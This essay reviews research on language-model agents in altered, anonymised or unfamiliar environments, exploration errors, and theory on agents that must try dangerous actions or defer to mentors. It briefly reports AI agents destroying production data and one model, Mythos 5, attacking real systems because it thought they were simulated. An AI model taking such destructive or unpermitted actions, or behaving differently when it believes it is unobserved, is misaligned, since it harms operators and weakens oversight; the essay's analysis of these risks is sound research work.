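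An altered environment is a familiar one where researchers have changed a rule, a name, a location or a tool's behaviour. If an agent does well in the original and badly in the altered version, it may have acted on what it expected instead of what it could observe, or the change may have made the task harder. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks when a mug is on the kitchen counter and 70% when the mug is in a bedroom drawer. It may have kept searching the kitchen because mugs are usually there, or it may have run out of steps because a closed drawer takes longer to search. Researchers can avoid this problem by making both versions equally hard, as in *Experience Rot*, where neither `attendees` nor `guests` is the harder name for a field.

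Anonymised environments replace meaningful names with arbitrary ones, so that a command called `read_file` might become `fn_x9`. The agent then has to work out what things do from what it observes. An early test, *ToolSandbox* (2024), included a mild version that renamed `send_message` to `messages_0` but kept the tool's description. One objection is that real systems have meaningful names and agents are supposed to use them. Anonymised tests also don't measure whether misleading names would fool an agent, because arbitrary names suggest nothing about what a command does.

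### Familiar tools with changed rules

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents read a tool's description or just go by its name. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer questions about places in Beijing using 12 tools, such as one that finds a place's name from its phone number. One copy learned by imitating correct examples, and another learned by reinforcement, with rewards for correct answers. They then altered the tools in several ways:

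- A tool kept its familiar name, but its description now forbade using it.
- A tool that used to multiply a price by 0.5 now multiplied it by 0.1.
- Random identifiers replaced the tools' names.
- Two tools swapped places, so that the agent needed the result of the second before it could use the first.

The copy trained by imitation often called the forbidden tool. After 800 training steps, its accuracy on this test was 50.4 percentage points below the baseline with unaltered tools, compared with 29.8 points for the model before training. The copy trained by reinforcement handled most of the changes better. Both did much worse when the order of the tools changed, often acting as if the old order still applied even though the descriptions gave the new one.

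Imitating only clean examples seems to have caused much of the problem. When Lv and colleagues added disturbances, such as reworded tool names and unexpected replies, to 30% of the training examples, the shortfall on the forbidden tool shrank from 50.4 points to 4.1. They generated these disturbances without using the specific changes in the test.

The misleading beliefs in this experiment came from 6,050 training examples about a few tools, not from pretraining. The cause is unusually clear because the researchers knew exactly what the model had learned about each tool. But the results don't show how strong a belief is when it comes from thousands of manuals and forum posts seen in pretraining.

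A larger test uses published MCP servers, which are programs that offer tools to AI agents through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined the release histories of 515 such servers and found that 54.6% of the original tools had changed or disappeared by the latest version. They then had a language model make similar changes to 123 servers, and ran 12 models on 201 tasks before and after the changes. Performance fell by 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

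Outdated beliefs may explain little of this drop. The agents received the current tool descriptions at the start of each run, so the changes were documented. Adding or modifying tools hurt performance most, while removing unneeded ones had almost no effect. An extra tool makes the right choice harder for any agent, even one with no knowledge of the old version, and the tasks already offered about 26 tools on average. Liu and colleagues had also selected tasks that were solvable with the original tools, which tends to make any other version look worse. A fairer comparison would include tasks selected the same way for the changed servers.

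### Commands without meaningful names

*ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) replaced the names of 28 commands with random identifiers and disguised the inputs, the output labels and the words for success and failure. An agent had to solve five tasks in a row, such as finding the ID of a corrupted log file, and could use what it learned in one task in later ones. In some versions, the names also changed between tasks, commands failed at random, or the agent had to finish within a few actions.

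| Version | Average of 15 models | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal names | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled names | 32% | 10% | 100% |
| Scrambled, and names change between tasks | 23% | 0% | 100% |
| Scrambled, with random failures | 26% | 5% | 100% |
| Scrambled, with a limit on actions | 19% | 5% | 70% |
| All of these at once | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Each percentage is the share of 20 episodes in which the agent solved all five tasks. This is a strict measure, and Claude Sonnet 5 still solved an average of 2.85 of the five tasks in the hardest version. Models also varied widely around the averages. With scrambled names, three models completed every episode, while nine completed 10% or fewer. Names therefore help many models a great deal, but the strongest can manage without them when nothing else changes.

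When the command names changed between tasks, agents usually had a correct list of what each command used to do. They could have used it to deduce which command now did what, but they kept testing old assumptions or tried the commands one after another. Longer reasoning mainly led to more of this searching.

Trying everything was harmless here because the scrambled commands only looked things up. If one of them had erased the disk, an agent trying commands in random order until it found the one it needed would have had a 50% chance of erasing the disk first. That chance doesn't depend on the total number of commands, because the destructive command and the needed one are equally likely to come up first. With three destructive commands, the chance is 75%. An agent that erased the disk would still get full marks if it was scored only on finding the right command in the end.

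In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) had agents explore a grid map that they discovered cell by cell. Some cells held subtasks with arbitrary labels instead of names, and the agent had to complete these in a certain order to reach the goal. The researchers counted an exploration error when an agent needed to find something new but made a move that no sensible search would include, such as circling through cells it already knew.

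Across 13 models, exploration errors accounted for almost all of the variation in success rates (R² = 0.947, with errors on a logarithmic scale), while errors in using what the agent had already found accounted for almost none (R² = 0.006). The first relationship is strong partly by definition, because an agent cannot complete a subtask it never finds.

Park and colleagues also restored meaningful names in a set of pasta-cooking tasks. This raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 45%, and it explored more sensibly. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, making more exploration errors but fewer errors in using what it had found. They think the names biased Gemini towards acting on what it already knew. All the names were accurate, so the comparison measures only the effect of a correct prior. Measuring the harm from a wrong one would require a version with misleading names, like the ice cream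 that was really spikes in the video game.

In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) anonymised a task by scrambling real data on two proteins so that models could not answer from memory. Agents had a fixed number of simulated experiments with noisy results, and chose each time whether to try a new candidate or re-test an old one. Three of the five models used most of their experiments for re-testing. They had run short of new candidates worth trying, and they re-tested less when they had a list of untried ones. Removing a model's prior knowledge thus also removes its main source of ideas about what to try, so a poor result in such a test may reflect a lack of ideas more than a reluctance to explore.

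### Unfamiliar games

An environment can also be unfamiliar because of how it looks as text. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, measured this with perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options a model seems to choose between when it predicts the next piece of text. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, each square can hold one of seven symbols, so blind guessing among them would give a perplexity of 7. The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B had a perplexity of 163.9 on Sokoban boards, but 6.0 on the plain-English descriptions in ALFWorld.

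The researchers then trained the model on Sokoban with reinforcement learning. Its success rate on a single attempt rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeded fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. They call this exploration collapse, because the model gets better at one approach and tries fewer others. In ALFWorld and the shopping simulation WebShop, both measures rose.

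The pattern was less consistent in other small models. In Sokoban, the eight-attempt figure rose for two of the four models tested and barely changed for a third. In FrozenLake, a game about crossing ice without falling into a hole, the figure fell for all four.

Much of the difficulty in Sokoban came from the notation. Chen and colleagues kept the rules of the game the same but added the coordinates of the player, boxes and targets to each board, which lowered the perplexity to 19.6. The same kind of training then brought the model's success rate to 52.7%. First teaching it to predict the next board raised this to 59.8%, and its success rate within eight attempts to 69.5%.

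Like other detectors of unusual inputs, perplexity on the state text can reveal an input shift but would miss many outcome shifts.

Newer models have improved quickly at learning unfamiliar games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games whose rules the player has to work out by playing, and people can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, released the games in March 2026, it reported that the highest score by a leading model was about 0.5%. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% using its standard harness, the program that connects a model to the game. Failures by models from 2024 or 2025 are therefore a poor guide to what current models can learn.

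On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its prompt. The model was the same, so the 37-point gap comes from the surrounding program. An agent may do badly in a new environment because it loses track of what it has already seen, even if it could learn the rules. Similarly, GPT-4.1's success rate on the grid maps rose from 63.0% to 92.6% when Park and colleagues gave it an organised record of what it had found. The standard harness gives the fairer figure for comparing models or following progress over time.

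### Look Before You Leap

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured agents' exploration without giving them a task. They placed each agent in a simulated environment, told it to learn as much as it could, and allowed up to 100 steps. The environments were ALFWorld, the science simulation ScienceWorld, and TextCraft, where the agent gathers materials and combines them according to hidden recipes.

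For each environment, they drew up a list of checkpoints from the simulator's internal data. These were places to visit, objects to examine and actions that work there, such as opening a particular drawer. Their measure, exploration checkpoint coverage (ECC), is the share of the list that the agent reaches. With M checkpoints c₁ to c_M, and τ for the record of what the agent did and saw,

ECC(τ) = (1/M) × Σ 1[cᵢ ∈ τ]

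where 1[cᵢ ∈ τ] is 1 if the record shows that the agent reached checkpoint cᵢ and 0 if it doesn't. An agent that reaches 12 of 40 checkpoints has a coverage of 30%. A program checks this by matching text, so no language model has to judge it.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | TextCraft | Average coverage | Effect of its notes on later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.3% | 32.1% | 15.2% | 22.2% | −0.7 points |
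| The same, after task-only training | 11.2% | 15.4% | 11.3% | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.5% | 29.3% | 20.6% | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| The same, after task-only training | 32.8% | 12.9% | 10.8% | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.8% | 33.7% | 22.1% | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.3% | 38.7% | 57.6% | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 96.8% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Task-only training, which is reinforcement learning that rewards the agent only for completing tasks, lowered coverage for both models that received it. In one example, an agent trained this way looked at a list of furniture in a bedroom and immediately stopped exploring. It then wrote a summary based on its prior knowledge of how households generally work, and added that it needed to explore to learn more.

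Some of the low scores come from stopping early. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B used an average of only 19 of its 100 steps. But the models also differed greatly in how well they used their steps. In ScienceWorld, Qwen3-4B covered 29.3% in 88 steps, while Claude Opus 4.5 covered 89.3% in 98.

The last column of the table shows a second experiment, in which each model explored and then summarized what it had learned, and Qwen3-4B attempted tasks with that summary in its prompt. Qwen3-4B did slightly worse with summaries from weak explorers than with no summary. Ye and colleagues call this procedure explore-then-act, and they also tried training models for it. Their method mixes ordinary tasks and exploration sessions at a ratio of five to one, using the coverage score as the reward for exploration.

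| Training of Qwen3-4B | Success, straight to the task | Success, exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.4% | 21.2% |
| Tasks only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Exploration only | 48.7% | 52.1% |
| Tasks and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

The agent with mixed training did better even when it went straight to the task, possibly because it was better at recovering from errors. In the failed ALFWorld-style runs that the researchers examined, the agent trained only on tasks often repeated an action that had just failed, such as trying to cool a mug with a fridge when it wasn't at the fridge. It never recovered from an error in those runs, whereas the agent with mixed training did so 20.1% of the time.

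They then altered ALFWorld in three ways, with 274 tasks each. One version moved objects to unusual places, such as a mug to a bedroom drawer. Another changed what an action requires, for example by closing a container that is normally open. The third added objects that resemble the target. Success fell substantially for the agent trained only on tasks. It fell less for the agent with mixed training, which had the highest success rate and the smallest decline when it explored first.

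The added distractors and closed containers would slow down any agent, so the decline alone doesn't show that the agent relied on a wrong prior. Comparing two agents in the same altered house is more informative, because both face the same extra difficulty. But an agent that explores first gets extra steps in that house before its task begins. The comparison without a separate exploration phase is therefore the fairest evidence for the training, and the agent with mixed training held up better there too.

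### Coverage and success leave out losses

The exploration prompt in *Look Before You Leap* tells the agent not to assume how an action behaves, but to "execute it and observe the actual result". This is good advice in a simulated kitchen, where the agent's actions have no lasting consequences, but on a company's server it would mean deleting directories to find out what happens.

The coverage score rewards the same behaviour, because an action counts only if the agent completes it successfully. Suppose a server has ten directories, and the checkpoints are to find, open and delete each one. An agent that finds and opens all ten but deletes none scores 20 out of 30, or 67%, while one that also deletes them all scores 100%. The prompt asks agents to note which actions are irreversible, but the formula doesn't penalise taking them. Ye and colleagues recommend permission controls and human oversight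 for high-stakes uses.

Success rates have a similar gap. In FrozenLake, falling into a hole ends the attempt, yet the eight-attempt measure counts one safe crossing and seven falls as a full success. This is reasonable for judging whether a model tries varied solutions, but it hides how often the model falls, which matters most when a fall is permanent. An agent that learns from each accident can also score very well on average. If it destroys the only important directory on its first task and then handles nine harmless tasks correctly, its success rate is 90%.

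### What a direct test needs

A test of how agents handle a misleading prior would need four things:

1. **A planted hazard.** The environment contains an irreversible danger that contradicts the usual case, such as a `tmp` directory with the only copy of the payroll files.
2. **A safe way to find it.** Listing the directory shows the payroll files, and a log shows that nobody has backed them up.
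3. **A count of first losses.** Each run starts with a fresh agent, and the researchers record whether it destroys the files the first time it has the chance.
4. **A matched control.** Another server looks the same until the agent checks, but its `tmp` directory really does hold only temporary files.

None of the tests above has all four. *Experience Rot* has paired versions and safe ways to look up a change, but the actions it tested were easy to undo. The video-game study counted deaths when the game's pictures were misleading, but its players were people and could start again.

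The agent needs a safe way to check which server it is on. Otherwise, a loss could reflect a hazard it had no way to detect rather than bad judgement. The ordinary server is the control, used to identify agents that avoid losses by refusing to do anything. For example, if the task is to free up disk space, which on the ordinary server means deleting `tmp`, an agent that always refuses will fail the task there. A simple score is the rate of completed tasks on the ordinary server minus the rate of losses on the hazardous one.

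| What the agent does | Completes the task on the ordinary server | Destroys the files on the hazardous server | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always deletes | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never deletes | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Deletes half the time, at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Checks, then decides correctly | 100% | 0% | 100 |

Researchers could also repeat the test with the directory renamed `d_7f3a` on both servers. If agents destroyed the payroll files in 40% of runs under the familiar name and 10% under the meaningless one, the familiar name would account for 30 of the 40 percentage points. This would separate the effect of a misleading name from the effect of a missing warning. Researchers could then add the missing fact to the prompt to test whether agents destroy the files because they don't know about the hazard or for some other reason.

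Researchers choose how often the hazard appears in such a test, so the losses would not show how often agents cause accidents in ordinary work. If agents destroy the files in 40% of hazardous runs, and one real server in 10,000 has the hazard, the expected rate is 0.4 × 1/10,000, or four losses in 100,000 tasks. If only one server in 100,000 has it, deleting without a check could be the best choice at the costs in the earlier server example. A fair test would therefore use hazards that are common or damaging enough to justify the check.

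It would also take many runs and many kinds of hazard. By the rule of three, 300 independent runs without a loss show only that the loss rate is probably below 1%, and 300 copies of the same server with different file names are hardly independent. The test servers would also have to look real. Mythos 5 attacked real systems because it thought they were simulated, and an agent that thought a test server was simulated might delete files it would have checked on a real one.

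## Must some dangers be discovered by trial?

The test with the payroll files gives the agent a safe way to find the hazard, but real systems don't always offer one. If an agent can't read about a danger, observe it safely or ask somebody who knows, it seems that only an accident can teach it. The argument for this view has three premises:

1. The agent's prior leaves some hazards uncovered.
2. Nothing short of trial would reveal some of these hazards.
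3. The agent has to act where such hazards may lie.

If all three are true, the agent will discover some hazards by trial.

### Who has to make the trial?

The losses at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club show that priors do not cover every hazard. Better training would cover more hazards, but not all of them.

The same incidents give little support to the premise that some dangers must be discovered by trial. Railway let customers look up a volume before deleting it, the restored state file listed the whole course platform, and a directory listing would have shown the junctions that led to the 48,218 live files. In each case an accident revealed a danger that a safe observation could have revealed. People can also sometimes predict a danger from theory, as chemists did with ozone depletion.

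When a danger can't be observed safely, one trial may still be enough to warn everyone. Suppose a new storage device has an unknown fault that erases the data when the disk is exactly full. Some user has to lose data first, but every other agent can then read about it. The benefit depends on how fast the warning spreads. If 1,000 agents would each meet the fault once, spread evenly over 100 days, and a warning takes a day to reach them, about ten will lose data instead of 1,000.

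An agent can learn little about a local fact from other companies' accidents, but it can ask the employee who put the payroll files in `tmp`. It may have difficulty finding that employee, but it can learn about the files this way without deleting anything.

An agent therefore needs to make the trial itself only if the fact is specific to its system, no safe observation would show it, and nobody it can ask knows it. A server that has run for six years without a restart may be such a case, because some faults appear only when a machine starts up. Records from other servers might show that 2% fail to restart, but not whether this one will. Even then, the operators can copy the data to another machine first, so that they lose only time if the restart fails.

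The conclusion is worrying only if the hazard can't be discovered without a *harmful* trial, which is probably true of far fewer hazards than need a trial of some kind. The first human dose of a new drug may be such a trial, since people sometimes react differently from laboratory animals, though doctors limit the harm by starting with a small dose.

The premise that the agent has to act applies more to an agent's work as a whole than to any single decision. An agent can refuse to restart the server. But refusing everything has a downside too, as in Liaw and Plaut's example of the agent that never commits, and doing nothing can be dangerous, as when a car stops in the fast lane of a motorway. An agent that does any work will accept some small risks that it can't reduce further, and these add up over many actions.

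The argument therefore supports the statistical conclusion that among many agents taking many actions, some will discover hazards by trial. It doesn't follow that any particular agent must do so, or that those hazards could only have been discovered by trial.

### What asymptotic optimality demands

Cohen and colleagues prove a much stronger result about asymptotically optimal agents. An agent is asymptotically optimal if it eventually acts as well as possible, from whatever position it has reached, in every computable environment. An environment is computable if a computer program could calculate its responses or their probabilities. Some computable environments are very strange. One example in the paper gives a reward only when the agent correctly states whether the number of the current step is prime.

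Let V^π be the average future reward an agent can expect if it follows its policy π, with later rewards counting for less, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let V* be the highest value any policy could achieve from the same position. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the gap V* − V^π to shrink to zero with probability 1. The weak version requires only that the average gap over all steps so far shrink to zero, so the agent may still make large mistakes as long as they become rare.

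*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defined both versions and proved that no agent could satisfy the strong one in the setting it studied. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later constructed an agent that satisfies the strong version. The agent, called Inq, is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

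The standard is very lenient in one respect. An agent that has fallen into a trap where every action earns nothing is acting optimally, because no policy could do better from there. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues object to the standard because it counts an agent that chooses Hell in their "Heaven or Hell" problem as a success from then on.

In another respect it is extremely demanding, because the agent must eventually discover every opportunity, however rare. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and some feature of the environment is visible only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Over its entire existence, the expected number of times the agent explores at those steps is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, so it may never learn what the feature does.

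### Why such an agent destroys itself

The theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "Heaven", meaning that no course of action brings the agent's value ever closer to 1. Maximum rewards may still occur infinitely often, as long as they don't fill nearly all of the future the agent cares about.

Under this assumption, for any event, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or lose access to it. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to a recognisable kind of situation from which following a fixed plan for a fixed number of steps would cause the event with probability at least ε, for some ε above zero. The result is slightly weaker for a weakly optimal agent, where either the event happens or such situations stop making up a steady share of the agent's time.

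If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated", meaning unable to destroy itself. The term wouldn't suit a chess program, which never had the means to do so. But an autopilot probably can't fly an aircraft without also being able to crash it.

The proof depends on showing that the agent must keep trying everything. Suppose the plan is to delete a certain directory. The agent has done this three times with bad results and never does it again, although it keeps having the chance.

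1. Some other computable environment behaves exactly like the true one until the fourth deletion, and then pays the maximum reward for ever.
2. The agent never makes the fourth deletion, so its experience is the same in both environments, and it behaves the same way in both.
3. In the other environment, it keeps passing up a value of 1. Its own value stays below 1 by some fixed amount, because the true environment has no Heaven and the agent has seen no difference between the two.
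4. The gap between the best possible value and its own therefore never closes, so the agent isn't asymptotically optimal after all.

The same reasoning applies after every deletion from the fourth on, so the agent must carry out the plan infinitely often. If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving N separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^N. With ε = 0.001, this limit is about 0.005% after 10,000 attempts.

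Knowing about the danger would not save this agent. A note in the directory saying "do not touch, no backup" would not help, and neither would a thousand earlier disasters, because the next deletion could still lead to paradise. The theorem therefore shows that an agent which must never miss an opportunity has to keep taking actions it is almost certain are deadly, not that trial is the only way to learn about a danger. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful.

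### Does the theorem apply to real agents?

No deployed agent needs to be asymptotically optimal, and nobody has shown that a language-model agent is. The theorem also guarantees only that destruction or incapacitation happens eventually, which could be long after a company would have switched the agent off. It is more useful as an argument against asymptotic optimality, a goal some theorists had set for learning agents, than as a forecast about a programming assistant.

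Cohen and colleagues themselves identify AIXI as an exception. This idealised agent always chooses the best action given its beliefs about all computable environments, and it may stop exploring when those beliefs no longer justify the risk. They illustrate this with a simpler agent that has two actions. One always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns a 50% probability to the switch never happening. Each step's reward is weighted at 90% of the previous step's.

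At the start, the agent assigns a 25% probability to the second action already giving a reward. Trying it once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.5875, which is better than 0.5, so it explores. Suppose it tries the action at step 100 and gets nothing. It now assigns a 99% probability to the action never giving a reward, and another attempt is worth at most about 0.46, so it stops permanently. The agent no longer has to try everything, but it will miss the reward if the action starts giving one at step 101. The example contains no danger, only a loss of half a point per attempt, but a danger would give the agent even more reason to stop.

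Readers raised this on the discussion site LessWrong, under Cohen's post *curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*. Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't recommend agents that act optimally on their beliefs. Cohen replied that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal for some prior. Another reader argued that the theorem covers universes where the laws of physics change tomorrow, which a sensible agent can ignore. Cohen agreed only that people are "pretty sure" about this, and said that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty an agent must still choose between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

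Both sides are right, but about different beliefs. To escape the theorem, an agent needs to dismiss possibilities like the paradise after the fourth deletion. This is safe and sensible, and a pretrained model presumably does it, since nothing in its training text resembles them. But the model may also dismiss the possibility that this `tmp` directory holds the payroll files. The theorem doesn't require an agent to dismiss dangers too. An agent could ignore unlikely benefits from an irreversible action and still take unlikely losses seriously. Pretraining alone doesn't make this distinction, because it lowers the probability of whatever is rare in the text, good or bad.

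In a comment drafted for the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah argued that some exploration is safe even without a mentor. He tries unfamiliar foods because he is unsure whether he will like them but confident that they won't poison him. An agent can explore in the same way if it has a good model of its environment and tries only what it is confident will cause no permanent harm. This reasonably describes how careful people learn, and how an agent might try different ways of sorting a report. But it gives no protection when that confidence is wrong, as with the weedkiller in the lemonade bottle.

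Cohen's advice in the post is blunter: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He recommends that a person or another trusted party explore for the agent.

### Letting a mentor explore

Mentee, the agent that Cohen and colleagues propose, explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions. It starts with beliefs about the environment and about how the mentor behaves, and it estimates how much both would change if the mentor took over for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to defer. When it doesn't defer, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward.

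Mentee measures the change by comparing its probability for each hypothesis before (w) and after (w′) the mentor acts, then adding up w′ × log(w′/w) over all hypotheses. Suppose Mentee is unsure whether a server is harmless or ruinous, and watching the mentor would settle the question.

| Mentee's confidence that the server is harmless | Information it expects to gain |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit |
| 90% | 0.47 bits |
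| 99% | 0.08 bits |
| 99.999% | 0.0002 bits |

The probability that Mentee defers is proportional to the expected gain, up to a limit. With 99.999% confidence, it would therefore defer about 5,500 times less often than with 50%, even if the server is in fact ruinous. This calculation leaves out anything Mentee might learn about the mentor's habits. Apart from that, a confident false belief stops it from asking much as it stops agents that ask only above a risk threshold.

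Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's probability of deferring falls to zero and that its value eventually at least matches the mentor's. Mentee starts with a finite amount to learn, so its expected gains can't stay large forever. Once it has nothing left to learn from the mentor, it can accurately predict how well the mentor would do, and would switch to the mentor's approach if its own were worse.

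The guarantee is lenient in the same way as asymptotic optimality, because it compares Mentee with a mentor who takes over from Mentee's current position. If Mentee has already destroyed the payroll files, the mentor can't restore them either. Cohen and colleagues also state that only the exploration is safe. Mentee could still destroy itself while acting on its own judgement if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

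Mentee was tested on a 10 × 10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points per step forever. Other cells gave a reward of 1 point three-quarters of the time. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than its mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 7% of steps.

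This shows that an agent can surpass a mediocre mentor without making the dangerous trials itself. But Mentee initially assigned each cell a 25% chance of being a trap, which was close to the true figure and high enough to make it careful. The experiment didn't include the harder test of a pretrained agent that was sure most cells were safe.

Mentors can also help by blocking dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues consider this better if the mentor can recognise the danger, because it interferes less with the agent's work. They still prefer to have the mentor act, because a very dangerous plan may be so complicated and unfamiliar that a person would never carry it out, yet that person may not see the danger when an agent proposes it. Grigorev's approval of the command that destroyed his course platform shows how a person can miss such a danger.

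### When asking for help is enough

Mentee's guarantee depends on beliefs about every possible environment, which no computer could store or update in full. Plaut and colleagues (2024) replace those beliefs with an assumption about similar situations. In each of T rounds, their agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding it is the product of the chances from all T rounds.

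The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from what the mentor does. Its regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

Their similarity assumption, which they call local generalisation, is that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one. If μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action a in situation x, and π(x) is the mentor's action there, then for any two situations x and x′

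|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

where L is a fixed number. If L is 0.5 and the situations are 0.02 apart, following the advice for the wrong one changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

Even with this assumption, an agent that asks in a shrinking share of rounds can face near-certain catastrophe. To prove it, Plaut and colleagues divide a line of possible inputs into many short sections and set the right action for each section independently, so the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. For example, take 10,000 sections, a million rounds, L = 1, and an agent that asks 1,000 questions. The agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections where it has never asked. Each wrong guess carries at most a 0.00005 chance of catastrophe, but about 450,000 wrong guesses leave the agent with less than a 1 in 50,000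 chance of avoiding it. A mentor who knows the right action in every section would avoid catastrophe for certain.

They get a positive result by adding the assumption that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. (The class must have finite Littlestone dimension, or finite VC dimension with inputs that don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases. Roughly, it must not be so flexible that it can fit every pattern.) The agent mostly follows its best guess of the mentor's policy. It asks the mentor occasionally at random, and also whenever the current input is too far from every earlier input where the mentor took the action the agent is considering. Its regret and its rate of asking both approach zero.

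The approach can be extremely slow. If an input consists of n numbers, the bound on regret after T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n + 1)), apart from a logarithmic factor. With ten numbers, halving the bound takes about two million times as many rounds. Most descriptions of a company's server would need far more than ten numbers.

The bound also compares the agent only with its mentor. Plaut and colleagues say that a high-stakes application needs a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists. An employee who knows the system may be a good enough mentor for environment-specific hazards, but when a hazard is unprecedented, the mentor may know no more than the agent. The islanders on Rongelap would have been no safer if an agent had planned Castle Bravo and asked the task force's fallout experts for help.

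The 2024 result concerns only avoiding catastrophe, and it compares the agent and mentor on the same series of inputs. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues also require the agent to earn rewards, in environments where its actions have permanent effects and nobody resets it. They compare its rewards with those the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. An agent that goes to Hell while its mentor goes to Heaven therefore falls further behind the mentor in every later round.

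They prove that the agent's average shortfall per round and its rate of asking can both approach zero. This connects to the earlier result because an action can do permanent damage by changing which states the agent reaches later. If an algorithm avoids catastrophe under every way of assigning danger that fits the similarity assumption, it must also keep the agent's later states close to the mentor's, so the agent's total reward cannot fall far behind the mentor's.

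The researchers say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)), where T is the number of rounds and n is how many numbers describe each situation. With ten numbers and a million rounds, that is about 534,000 questions, more than half of all rounds, and constant factors could make it larger. They suggest that starting the agent with existing data could reduce the number considerably. Pretraining supplies a great deal of such data, but also the false beliefs that come with it.

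### What counts as similar

The similarity assumption is plausible for many decisions. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm across, which probably carry nearly the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, the assumption could fail for a description based on size alone. They reply that a better description would place the two spots far apart, because they would differ in what matters. The agent has to measure distances as if it were using this better description, though it doesn't have to construct the description itself.

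That requirement is hard to meet for an agent that misjudges what is familiar. Suppose it compares directories mainly by name and puts the payroll `tmp` at a distance of 0.01 from an ordinary one where the mentor approved deletion. Following that advice in the payroll directory would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 1 to 0, so L would have to be at least 100. The guarantee allows for this in principle, but its bound on regret grows in proportion to L, so it would be very weak for any realistic number of rounds. Meanwhile, the agent doesn't ask the mentor for help because the input looks familiar.

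The two servers that look exactly alike cause a different problem. If the description leaves out what distinguishes them, the mentor in the model has to choose the same action on both, so it can't be both safe and useful. If the description includes it, the agent has to measure a difference it can't see. The 2025 paper lists full observability among its limiting assumptions, and says that measuring distances perfectly is like having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody knows how to build.

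In practice, a mentor can look at things the agent hasn't seen. An employee who remembers the payroll files can warn the agent about a directory that looks ordinary, but only if something prompts the agent to ask. The random questions in these algorithms provide some protection because they don't depend on the agent's sense of what is familiar. But if the agent asks about a random 1% of its deletions, it will still go ahead with a misjudged one 99% of the time.

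### Learning without a mentor

An agent with nobody to ask can still abstain, and Liaw and Plaut study when it should. Their agent can either abstain or commit to an existing policy that works well in a familiar central case. Committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The only restriction is that the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between inputs, which limits how bad a situation near the familiar case can be.

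They prove that the agent has to consider how unfamiliar an input is before committing for the first time. If inputs are unfamiliar enough that their average distance from the centre is infinite, an agent that always commits in the first round can have an infinite expected loss. Many standard algorithms do commit in the first round, because they begin by trying every option at least once.

The paper's own algorithm draws a boundary around the familiar case, at a distance equal to the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, and never commits beyond it. It divides the space inside into small boxes. In each box, it commits until the results show that the policy does harm there, then abstains permanently. For a million rounds, the distance to the boundary is about 13.8. If L is 0.5, the agent loses at most about 7 from a single commitment near the boundary, which is a small loss over so many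 rounds.

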